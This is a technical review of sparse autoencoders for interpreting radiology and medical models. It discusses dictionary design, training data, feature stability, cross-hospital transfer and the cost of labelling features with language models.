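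Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on Google's Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features and five nested levels, the smallest with 2,048. Since nobody knows the true list of a language model's concepts, they used a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They trained a simple classifier to find each letter's direction in the activations, then measured how often the matching feature failed to activate on words beginning with that letter because a narrower feature activated instead. With 40 active features per token, this absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. The Matryoshka autoencoder needed an average of one feature per letter, versus three for the ordinary one.

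With the Matryoshka design, variance explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. Across dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, the Matryoshka design improved or held steady with size on almost all measures, while the other designs often got worse. This is the best evidence that a large dictionary doesn't have to lose general concepts, although the concept tested, the first letter of a word, is very different from a clinical finding.

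The Matryoshka design did not make features easier to label. In an automated test of 1,000 features, it scored about the same as ordinary BatchTopK. Correcting MAIRA-2's autoencoder, which had its nested groups in reverse order, might therefore reduce gaps and duplicates without raising the share of features with good labels above 1.8%. Bouzid and colleagues also found that their Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructed activations better than the ordinary BatchTopK one, the opposite of the result on Gemma. The large first group would make the nesting requirement easier to meet, but that should only narrow the gap between the two designs, not reverse it, so the result remains unexplained.

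Nesting also leaves the choice of features partly arbitrary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting encourages early features to be general but doesn't ensure that the same features will appear in another training run or at another sparsity level. Two hospitals could train the same design on the same model and get different general features.

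### Is there a natural size?

Leask and colleagues asked whether some dictionary size yields the model's basic units, a complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They found evidence against this in both small and large dictionaries.

Inserting features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one tests whether the smaller dictionary is complete. If the error falls, the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the feature mostly duplicates what is already there. In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's error was 3.29 where that feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere, so the smaller dictionary lacked information that this feature captures.

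To test whether the features of large dictionaries can be broken down further, the team trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. GPT-4o-mini then had to pick the right feature out of five using only the descriptions of its parts. It succeeded for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

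The second test is less conclusive than the first. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts left out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. It also isn't always a defect for a feature to be divisible. "Left pleural effusion" combines a side and a finding, but a radiologist reports the two together and may prefer one feature for both.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. A small dictionary, or the early levels of a nested one, would be a sensible start for removing every mention of effusions from a report, because a single general feature is more likely to cover all cases. A larger dictionary is more promising for telling types of catheter apart. Leask and colleagues tested only two language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and offer no rule for predicting the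 best size. Researchers could run the same insertion test on a radiology model using MAIRA-2's released dictionaries. The test would show how many of the features gained between sizes 8,192 and 16,384 are new and how many are narrower versions of features in the smaller dictionary.

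## What data does the autoencoder need, and can a general-purpose one be reused?

An autoencoder can only learn features for patterns that occur in its training activations. For a report-writing model, researchers select those activations by choosing which imaging studies to run through the model and then which tokens of each study to keep.

### Which tokens to keep

Most of MAIRA-2's input consists of image tokens. In one example from Bouzid and colleagues, a study with three images takes 4,348 tokens, of which 4,107 are image tokens. They kept only 176 tokens, after removing all but the last token of each image (4,104 tokens) and the fixed wording of the prompt (68 tokens).

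The complete inputs from the 158,555 training studies would have produced about 532 million activations, or 4.4 terabytes for a single layer. Filtering reduced this to 34.7 million activations, about 6.5% of the total. Filtering also affects what the autoencoder learns, because the training loss is an average over tokens and image patches would have dominated it if the team had kept them all.

The team kept the last image token because the language model reads its input in order. A token halfway through an image can draw only on the patches before it, so anyone labelling a feature there would have to interpret an incomplete picture. The last token can draw on the whole image, but it is one vector in place of 1,369, presumably from the bottom right corner of a 37 × 37 grid. The model may represent a small nodule or the tip of a catheter mainly on the few tokens that cover it, and the autoencoder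 received none of those. It also can't produce heat maps like the ones Nakka made for mammograms, because those need a vector for every patch.

Discarding image tokens loses little if the text tokens already carry the visual findings by layer 15, as the LLaVA-NeXT results suggest. If they don't, one compromise would be to keep 25 tokens spread across each image, which would only raise the example from 176 tokens to 248.

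The source of the text also matters. Bouzid and colleagues recorded activations while MAIRA-2 processed findings written by radiologists. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues recorded them while RadVLM generated its own reports, which included mistakes. Generated reports are better for studying errors because they give the autoencoder examples of invented findings. However, findings that RadVLM tends to omit will be scarce in the autoencoder's training text.

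### How much is enough?

One pass through MAIRA-2's 34.7 million activations gives about 4,200 training steps at a batch size of 8,192. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that Google trained Gemma Scope, its public suite of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 language models, on 4 billion tokens for dictionaries with about 16,000 features and 16 billion for those with a million. MAIRA-2's autoencoder has a dictionary the same size as the smaller ones but was trained on less than a hundredth as much data.

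The gap is less serious than it looks, because an autoencoder can be trained on the same activations more than once. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) separates the number of distinct activations from the total number shown during training. The experiments used web text and layer 15 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 active features per token. For each training length, the paper compares runs on entirely fresh activations with runs that repeated a smaller set up to 128 times.

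With 640 million or more activations shown in total, a 16,000-feature dictionary needed only 20 to 40 million distinct ones to come within 0.005 of the best variance explained. A dictionary twice as large needed 40 to 80 million. Koriagin and colleagues describe the value of repetition with an effective number of activations:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

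Here $U$ is the number of distinct activations, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If $R^*$ were 10 (an invented value), 20 passes would be worth about as much as one pass over 9.5 times as many distinct activations. The fitted $R^*$ is smaller for larger dictionaries, so they benefit less from repetition.

By this standard, MAIRA-2's autoencoder had enough distinct activations for its size but too few passes over them. Twenty passes would bring the total to 694 million activations, counting repeats, without any new X-rays or further runs of MAIRA-2. The improvement might be modest, since the best 16,000-feature result on Llama rose only from 0.639 to 0.652 when the total went from 128 million to 640 million. The thresholds may also differ for an autoencoder with 256 active features trained on radiology reports. They already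 varied with the type of text in Koriagin and colleagues' tests, where a dictionary of 32,000 features needed 80 million distinct activations for mathematics and 40 million for Python code.

RadVLM's autoencoders have a more basic problem, which is too little training data. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had almost 231,000 image-report pairs for training and validation but used only 3,000 studies, which yield at most 1.5 million activations for 32,768 features. Based on the Llama results, an autoencoder of this size should have at least 26 times as many. Extra passes over the same data can't make up the difference. On Llama, 128 passes over one million activations gave a variance explained of 0.587, compared with 0.661 for 128 million fresh activations.

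Repetition also can't add a disease missing from the sample. A random set of 3,000 studies has a 37% chance of containing no case of a disease that occurs once in 3,000. The team reduced this risk by guaranteeing a minimum number of studies for each group of findings. But they assigned each study to a group by its primary label alone, so the minimum ensures that broad categories are represented, but not rare conditions within them.

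Choosing unusual examples can have a drawback too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with a method that picks activations as unlike the earlier picks as possible. The diverse sets gave better label scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. The method also tended to pick tokens with long activation vectors, so this result may not apply to choosing examples by diagnosis.

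More data probably wouldn't raise the share of well-labelled MAIRA-2 features much above 1.8%. Ghosh and colleagues found no consistent rise in label scores between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Koriagin and colleagues found only small changes in label scores once reconstruction had levelled off, and absorption got worse in their two larger dictionaries as the number of distinct activations grew.

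### Training on medical text alone

The subject of the training data may matter more than the amount. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a dictionary of limited size should cover one field instead of the whole web. They trained autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (50 million tokens). The dictionaries ranged from 16,384 features to about a million. Like Gemma Scope's autoencoders, theirs use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold for becoming active.

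The medical autoencoders explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every level of sparsity. Replacing Gemma's activations with the medical autoencoders' reconstructions also degraded its next-word predictions less than using Gemma Scope's.

The team then examined what each autoencoder had missed. For each activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, they fitted a linear map $B$ to predict the error:

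$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

If a linear model can predict an autoencoder's reconstruction error well, the error still contains linear directions that a better dictionary could have represented. The error was less predictable for the medical autoencoders than for Gemma Scope, which suggests that the medical autoencoders captured more of the linear structure in medical text.

The labels differ in subject more than in accuracy. Labels from the medical dictionary include infectious mononucleosis and injuries of the femur, both with a detection score of 1.00, while those from Gemma Scope include the word "often" (0.98) and forms of "get" (0.99). A few medical features seem to respond to wording more than medical meaning. One, labelled "Lapse Feature", is active on both mitral valve prolapse and uterine prolapse, which share little except the word "prolapse".

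The main weakness is the choice of text. About 183,000 of the 195,000 examples are questions from medical entrance exams, and none of the datasets consists of radiology reports. The description of the evaluation also leaves out which text the team used to compare reconstruction. If it was the same collection, the medical autoencoders had a large advantage, because they had trained on 49 million of its roughly 50 million tokens. A comparison on hospital notes would show whether the gain extends beyond exam questions.

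### Reusing a general autoencoder on MedGemma

*PSF-Med*, by Binesh Sadanandan and Vahid Behzadan, uses an unmodified general-purpose autoencoder to study why MedGemma 4B sometimes changes its answer when a user rewords a question.

The paper misidentifies its models. Its text describes MedGemma as built on Gemma 2 and the autoencoder as trained on it, but its configuration table lists the release gemma-scope-2-4b-it, where the "2" refers to the second edition of Gemma Scope. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2 as covering the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma 2 has no 4B model, and MedGemma 4B derives from Gemma 3 4B. The autoencoder therefore fits MedGemma much better than the text implies, although Google trained it on activations that medical training had not yet changed.

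The reported reconstruction quality is harder to believe. The paper gives 0.54% of variance unexplained with 77 features active per token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists reconstruction errors of 0.19 to 0.25 for Gemma 2 autoencoders with a similar number of features, 72 to 82 of them active. On Llama, a JumpReLU autoencoder with twice as many features and about 100 active left 24% of the variance unexplained. An autoencoder moved to a retrained model should do worse than these, but the reported result is many times better.

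The 0.54% error may be so low because of how it was scaled. If some entries of the activation vector are very large but nearly constant, the vector's squared length can be far greater than its variance. If it is 40 times greater, an autoencoder that misses 20% of the variance would miss only 0.5% of the squared length. Whatever the cause, the 0.54% shouldn't count as evidence that general autoencoders reconstruct medical activations almost perfectly.

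Feature 3818, which Sadanandan and Behzadan found, seems to respond to formal wording. Its strength is 302 to 386 for "Is there evidence of X?" and at most 50 for "Can you see X?". The word "evidence" alone doesn't explain this, since "Any evidence of X here?" gives only 68. When the feature is active, MedGemma tends to answer more cautiously.

To test whether the feature causes the changed answers, they removed its contribution from the activation for the reworded question:

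$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{para}} - \Delta f_{3818}\,W_{dec,3818}$$

Here $x_{\text{para}}$ is that activation, and $\Delta f_{3818}$ is the change in the feature's strength between the two wordings. The rest of the activation stays the same, so this test doesn't depend on good reconstruction. In 158 cases where the answer had flipped, the edit undid an average of 45% of the shift in the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and it restored the original answer in 23 of them. The same edit barely changed the preference in 158 cases where the answer had been stable.

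Switching the feature off for every question reduced the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off an unrelated feature of similar strength left the flip rate at 15.4%, so the effect is specific to that feature. Rewriting each question into a fixed template is much simpler and needs no autoencoder. It reduced the flip rate to 12.4%, about two thirds of the reduction from switching the feature off, and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

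These results show that a general autoencoder can find a feature that matters in a medical model. But formality is common in ordinary text, so a general autoencoder is likely to have a feature for it. *PSF-Med* provides no evidence that the same autoencoder has features for a misplaced feeding tube or a small pneumothorax. O'Neill and colleagues cite a similar gap in earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, where autoencoders trained on general text lacked features for refusing a request but those trained on chat data had them.

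It therefore makes sense to try a public autoencoder first for questions about wording or tone, and to train a new one for questions about clinical findings. There would be better evidence for this choice if someone trained a radiology autoencoder at MedGemma's layer 17, with the same size and sparsity as Google's, and scored both on unseen X-ray studies.

### Would a second run find the same features?

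An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, and the features it learns depend on them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in these starting weights. When an autoencoder had 131,000 features and was trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of its features reappeared in another run.

Ghosh and colleagues asked how the amount of data affects this. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in a version trained on 500 million. A pair counted as a strict match if the encoder and decoder directions both selected the same counterpart and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

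| Training tokens | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Autoencoders trained on fewer tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but a good reconstruction score doesn't show that individual features are stable. In one pair of features with medium similarity, the feature from the smaller run concerned medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart concerned mathematical expressions and code.

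The table probably exaggerates the effect of data, because two runs on 500 million tokens wouldn't match perfectly either. Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure suggests that even those runs may match poorly. It is also unclear whether the small runs trained for as many steps as the large ones. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once, which is hard to reconcile with a constant batch size. If the small runs had fewer steps, some of the mismatch comes from short training.

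MAIRA-2's autoencoder also uses BatchTopK, and its 34.7 million training activations fall between the last two rows. If it behaves like the one for Gemma, fewer than a third of its features would reappear in a much longer run. The 288 well-labelled features might be more stable than the rest, but Bouzid and colleagues report no second run. Retraining with a new random start and looking for matches to those 288 would take little effort, since it requires no new labels. *PSF-Med* predicts that a different autoencoder would contain a feature with the same role as 3818, perhaps under another number, but doesn't test this either.

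Features that change between runs may still describe something real. Ghosh and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that these features carry little information individually but lie in subspaces that do reappear. This resembles the earlier result for dense features. It may therefore be safer to report groups of features than single ones.

A study of prostate tissue gives some support to this idea. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an autoencoder on the activations of an image-only model that encodes microscope slides. They then used pathologists' annotations to adjust the autoencoder so that 69 of its 2,048 features, in six overlapping groups, represented six tissue patterns. Over seven runs, three of them with independently trained autoencoders, the AUC of five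 groups changed by less than 0.01. The AUC of the sixth, which has only five features, ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. But the annotations steer every run toward the same six patterns, and MAIRA-2's autoencoder had no such guidance.

### Other hospitals and scanners

MAIRA-2 was trained on several chest X-ray datasets, but Bouzid and colleagues trained its autoencoder only on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from one hospital in Boston. Some features may reflect that hospital's equipment or writing style. MIMIC-CXR also replaces ages and dates with blanks to protect patients, as the printed example shows. A hospital's own records don't have those blanks, so a feature that responds to them would have nothing to detect there.

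Two papers on chest X-ray models tested whether edits based on MIMIC-CXR still work on other datasets. Switching off feature 3818 in MedGemma reduced flips on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, from 42.4% to 33.8%. The relative reduction was smaller than on MIMIC-CXR (20% against 31%), but the absolute reduction was larger because MedGemma flipped far more often on PadChest. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied their edits unchanged to 3,307 studies from IU-Xray and improved GREEN, an automated score of clinical accuracy, by a relative 7.7%. They conclude that the features belong to the model and not to the training data. The average improvement doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it doesn't show that each feature still responds to the same finding.

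Pathology researchers have examined the features more closely, although their models process only images and write no reports. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained their autoencoder on biopsies from one centre, then tested it on 339 biopsies that another group had scanned on three machines. The last two rows show how closely the system's cancer grades agreed with those of two pathologists, where 1 is perfect agreement.

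| | Leica | Grundium | Hamamatsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reconstruction error | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Named features' share of activation in tumours | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Agreement with pathologist 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Agreement with pathologist 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Reconstruction was slightly better on the Hamamatsu scans than on the others, but the named features were less active and the grades less accurate. A hospital that checked only the reconstruction error would have missed the problem. In other tests, the features carried over well. Without retraining, the group of features for cribriform glands, a pattern linked to worse outcomes, identified image patches with such glands at an outside hospital with an AUC of 0.85. That test covered only 21 patients, and the plausible range is 0.72 to 0.98.

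Some features represent the scanner more than the tissue. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on images of the same prostate samples from two scanning setups, then used a simple classifier to find the features that best distinguished the setups. When they predicted whether each patient's cancer would return, using the autoencoder's features instead of the original embedding raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.693 on the two familiar setups but lowered it from 0.614 to 0.609 on four unfamiliar ones.

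Removing the features most closely tied to one of the scanners raised the second figure to 0.622, but this required removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features. Part of the gain may come from having a simpler classifier. The team tried removing random features as a control, but only for a separate measure of how the images cluster, so it's unclear whether a simpler classifier contributed to the gain in the relapse results.

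The released MAIRA-2 autoencoders would allow a similar check on chest X-rays. Researchers could run them on studies from a second hospital and compare how often each of the 288 well-labelled features is active, after matching the two sets of patients by diagnosis. They could then rescore the existing labels on the new reports. If a feature is active about as often as before but its label's detection score falls, the feature's meaning has probably changed.

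## What does it cost to label every feature?

A language model can label a feature in one call, but checking the label takes many more. For MAIRA-2, nearly all the work was checking labels.

### From 16,299 features to 3.3 million calls

Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 50 examples of a feature in a single call. The prompt also contained six worked examples, which the team wrote with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These worked examples covered different kinds of answer, such as a finding, a position in the text, or a single token like the "IN" that begins "INDICATION".

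To score the label, GPT-4o then judged up to 200 new examples. The active ones came from the top fifth of the feature's activation strengths, whereas labelling had used the top tenth. On a small development set, GPT-4o judged examples better one at a time than several at once, so the team made a separate call for each.

The paper doesn't report the total number of calls, but 16,299 features with 200 examples each would need about 3.3 million. This is an upper estimate because rare features had fewer than 200 examples. The labelling itself took only 16,299 calls.

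### Tokens and dollars

Providers usually charge by the token, so estimating the cost requires knowing the prompt length. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI measured a similar scoring prompt, which had 725 tokens of fixed instructions and worked examples. A radiology example adds perhaps 200 tokens, since the sample radiology study in Bouzid and colleagues' paper has 241 tokens of text. One scoring call then takes about 925 tokens, and 200 calls take 185,000. The labelling call adds roughly 12,000, for a total of about 200,000 tokens per feature.

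*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) is the best guide to prices, and Bouzid and colleagues adapted its method. Its cost table implies about $0.35 per million input tokens for the open model Llama 70B and $3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates below use those 2024 prices and leave out the cost of the model's short answers, so the call counts are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

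| Features to label | Number of features | Scoring calls | Cost at $0.35 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2, layer 15, as published | 16,299 | 3.3 million | $1,100 | $9,800 |
| The same layer with an expansion factor of 16 | 65,536 | 13 million | $4,600 | $39,000 |
| All 32 layers with an expansion factor of 4 | 524,288 | 105 million | $37,000 | $315,000 |

A company can easily afford the first row, and a university group probably can too. The last row would be a serious expense for either, and it covers only one attempt. Bouzid and colleagues tried several prompts, example selections and text lengths, and comparing such choices fully would multiply the cost.

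Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588, or 0.6 cents per feature, compared with about 7 cents per feature for MAIRA-2. They used half as many examples and much shorter texts, but the main reason for the difference is that GPT-4o received the instructions again for every MAIRA-2 example, while EleutherAI's version of the method puts five examples in one prompt. Judging MAIRA-2's examples five at a time would reduce the scoring tokens by about 63%, though Bouzid and colleagues don't say how much this would have lowered accuracy.

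Writing labels is cheap compared with scoring them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million features, which looks too low. They used 40 examples of 32 tokens for each feature, so a million features need at least 1.28 billion tokens, or about $450 at the Llama price. Even so, writing a label would cost less than a tenth as much as scoring it. A method that produces labels for free therefore saves little if someone still has to score them in the usual way.

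Simulation, an older scoring method, uses a language model to predict the feature's activation strength at every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that this costs $18,700 per 100,000 features with Llama when the model works token by token, about 30 times as much as detection.

### Where the patient data may go

MAIRA-2's examples come from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset that researchers may not send to just any language model. PhysioNet, which distributes it, requires them to sign an agreement not to share the data with third parties, including through an API.

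PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested four services that researchers could use. The first was Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, provided researchers opted out of human review. Bouzid and colleagues ran GPT-4o through Azure, which fits that advice.

The newer guidance, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), is stricter and recommends no service by name. It strongly recommends models that researchers run themselves. Researchers who use an outside service must verify that it doesn't store the data, train on it or allow human review of it. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may be insufficient, because a service may log or cache the data internally. If researchers can't fully verify a service's practices, they must not use it.

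The warning about caching affects the cost because about 78% of each scoring prompt in the estimate is the same text every time, and a provider that caches this text can charge less. Researchers using a provider would have to make sure the cache holds only the instructions and no patient text, but on their own machine they can cache everything.

Running the model locally avoids the bill but takes computing time. EleutherAI ran a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one workstation graphics card. It took about 3 seconds to write a label and about 4 seconds to make a batch of five judgements. At that speed, MAIRA-2's dictionary would take about 33 days on one card, or a little over three days on ten. Radiology texts are longer, which would slow the work down, but processing many prompts in parallel would speed it up. Judging examples one at a time, as Bouzid and colleagues did, would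 take longer.

The guidance also limits the choice of labeller to models that a hospital or university can run. This may not lower label quality much on general text, since Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they found lower scores when a smaller model judged the labels, and small models are the easiest to run locally.

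A local medical model can process the X-rays themselves, which is a clear advantage. Renzulli and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, compressed to four bits per weight. For each feature, the model generated a name from 30 images, 15 of the strongest examples and 15 from the middle of the range, and then judged 60 more. They still describe the naming as computationally intensive. Applying their procedure to MAIRA-2's dictionary would require processing about 1.5 million images, counting repeats. PhysioNet's rules didn't require them to use a local model, because their images came from CheXpert, a different dataset.

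### Clinicians' time

The medical studies contain very little information about the cost of having clinicians check labels, mostly because this checking hasn't been done yet. Renzulli and colleagues write that validation by medical experts is still necessary, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) plan to have radiologists assess explanations for 100 chest X-ray cases.

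A rough estimate can start from Paulo and colleagues' work on general text, in which human raters compared 81 labels with 700 passages, or about nine per label. If a radiologist needed 30 seconds per passage (an assumed figure), checking MAIRA-2's 288 best labels would take about 21 hours. Checking all 16,299 would take nearly 1,200 hours, or 29 full working weeks. A research project could feasibly check the best 288, but checking every label would be hard to justify when so few score well.

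### Labelling fewer features

Medical researchers have mostly saved money by labelling only some of the features. The right way to choose them depends on the question.

Wesp and colleagues ranked features by how consistently they picked out the same organs, then had MedGemma 27B label the top 100 for each encoder. For each feature, the model saw the five least similar of the 20 images that activated it most strongly, so that the label would not be based on near-duplicates. Labelling only the top 100 reduces the number of calls from 8,192 to 100, but it leaves out features unrelated to organs, such as those for imaging artefacts.

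Tang and colleagues trained 100 sparse networks, each with 15,000 features, on a chest X-ray classifier and reduced the 1.5 million candidate features to 5,000. They kept features that were active on between 0.1% and 50% of images and whose strongest examples looked alike, then reviewed them by hand for clinical relevance. The lower limit removes any feature for a finding that appears in fewer than one image in 1,000.

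None of the 5,000 features has a label yet. The plan is to label them by giving Claude 4.5 Sonnet images and report excerpts from MIMIC-CXR, which would have to meet PhysioNet's conditions. There may also be fewer features to label, because the method described in the paper includes a language-model check of each feature that is expected to leave only 500 to 1,000. The 5,000 seem to have been selected without that check.

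Nooralahzadeh and colleagues avoided most labelling by selecting RadVLM features based on their effect on errors in the reports. For 12 features, they looked at the text examples that activated each one most strongly and wrote a tentative description of the feature.

Labelling a random sample of 500 MAIRA-2 features, as suggested earlier for comparing layers, would cost about 3% as much as labelling all of layer 15. A researcher would expect about nine of the 500 to have good labels, and the estimated share of features with good labels would usually fall between 0.6% and 3%. For the price of labelling layer 15 completely, the team could have sampled 500 features at each of the model's 32 layers.

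### Cheaper tests

Most of the money goes to scoring, so a cheap first test could save more than cheaper labels would. Paulo and colleagues tried a test in which a small embedding model turns the label and each example into vectors. If the label is good, its vector should lie closer to those of examples that activate the feature than to those of examples that don't. The test costs about $50 per 100,000 features, and its model has only 400 million parameters, so it would run on a hospital's own computer.

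Embedding scores are less accurate, with a correlation of 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for detection scores. Radiology reports are also so alike that their vectors may be hard to tell apart. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to filter out clearly bad labels, which would leave the expensive test for the promising ones.

Some features can be labeled without a language model. EleutherAI looked for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. They first checked whether 20 or fewer tokens made up most of a feature's strong activations, then placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature still activated. In GPT-2, a substantial share of the features in early layers passed. MAIRA-2's feature for "however" might pass too, and a list of tokens would describe it better than a sentence about clinical uncertainty.

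Four methods published in 2026 go further and change how features are labeled. All four were tested on general-purpose models, so their value for medical models is still unknown.

### Asking the model what it sees in a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, label a feature without any example images. They give a vision-language model a plain white image, add the feature's direction to the image encoder's activations at every position, and prompt the model to describe the image. If the feature stands for berries, the description should mention berries. Each label takes one pass through the model.

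The test used autoencoders with 8,192 features, trained on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. An image generator drew what each label described, and the label's score was how often these drawings activated the feature more strongly than random photographs did (chance would give 0.5).

| Source of the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature added | 0.68 | 0.66 |
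| Five strongest images, with heat maps | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Both together | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The blank image alone does worst, but it avoids labeling a feature as an animal when the feature stands for the background behind it. This error was common in labels based on the strongest images. Among 300 features chosen because the methods disagreed most, it happened 125 times with heat maps and never with the blank image. In radiology, a feature for a collapsed lung could similarly be labeled "chest tube" because the two so often appear together.

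The method is attractive for medicine because a blank image contains no patient data. It also provides a quality check that takes little compute, since labels based on the images that most strongly activate a feature tended to score better when the blank-image label agreed with them. MedGemma would be a natural model to try it on because it derives from Gemma 3. But the method works on features in an image encoder, and it depends on the language model being able to describe what the feature adds. Larger language models gave better labels, and a small medical one might describe every subtle opacity as "pneumonia". Scoring the labels would also require an image generator that can produce realistic X-rays.

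### Borrowing labels from a text dictionary

In Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, the labels already exist. Public databases contain labelled features for several language models, and the team trains the connector between image encoder and language model so that visual tokens fit one of these dictionaries. The training loss is

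$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\|\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e_\ell) - e_\ell\|_2^2$$

The first term rewards correct answers and captions. In the second, $e_\ell$ is a visual token's activation at layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e_\ell)$ is the text autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $M$ is the set of layers included. After training, a patch showing a dog should activate the feature already labeled "dog".

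The team estimates that relabelling the features of Gemma 2 2B would otherwise take about half a million requests. With the extra loss term, the strongest features matched something in the image more than three times as often on average. How often they matched the right place depended on the image encoder. With Gemma 2 2B, the strongest token lay inside the object's marked box 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 20% for CLIP.

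For a hospital, the main drawback is that the method changes the model. Retraining MAIRA-2's connector would produce a different model, and the labels would describe that model rather than the original. The team used about 1.26 million training examples, and the smaller language model usually became slightly worse at its tasks. The borrowed dictionary would also need features for clinical findings, which general text dictionaries may lack. A dictionary trained on radiology reports could supply them, but someone would first have to pay to label its features.

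### Naming features after tokens

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, build the names into the autoencoder's training. A language model has an embedding for every token in its vocabulary, which is a vector of the same length as the residual stream. For each feature direction $d_i$, they find the most similar token embedding $w_v$ and reward the autoencoder for moving closer to it:

$$s_i = \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{recon} - \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

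Naming each feature after its nearest token requires no examples and no calls to another model. Reconstruction was about as good as for an ordinary autoencoder. In GPT-2's first 11 layers, around 90% of features had a similarity above 0.8 to their nearest token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first layer reached 93% with a stronger reward, but few features in the last layer were close to any token.

A high similarity is weak evidence that the name is right, because training directly optimizes for similarity. The paper supports the names with case studies, where many of the names fit the nearby text, but it has no equivalent of a detection score.

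Naming features with single tokens is even harder for medical vocabulary. MAIRA-2's language model splits "pleural effusion" into four tokens, "ple", "ural", "eff" and "usion", and "pneumonia" into "p", "neum" and "onia". A feature that represents effusion well could therefore be labeled "eff". No single token could name "left pleural effusion" or "catheter tip too high", yet a detailed dictionary is useful in radiology because it makes such distinctions.

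### Starting from the finding

Researchers who have a particular finding in mind can search for its features and leave the rest of the dictionary unlabelled. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, does this efficiently for SDXL, a model that generates pictures. A segmentation model outlines the object in each picture. Baker then takes each feature's share of the total activation on that object, subtracts its share on other objects, and ranks features by the difference. If a feature supplied 4% of the activation on horses and 0.5% on other objects (invented numbers), its score would be 0.035.

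The next step determines how many of the top features are needed. A simple classifier classifies patches as inside or outside the outline, and a binary search finds the smallest set, up to 64 features, that keeps 95% of the accuracy obtained with all of them. The search generates no new pictures and uses 2,000 to 9,000 times less computation than some earlier methods. Baker tested it on 20 kinds of object.

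Renzulli and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea, which needed no language model, when they computed correlations between MedCLIP's features and clinical classes. Baker's method would add the location of the finding and allow several features to represent it together, which matters if a concept has split across features. But it would need outlines of findings, which are expensive in medicine because experts usually draw them. The mammography and tumour datasets from earlier studies have such markings.

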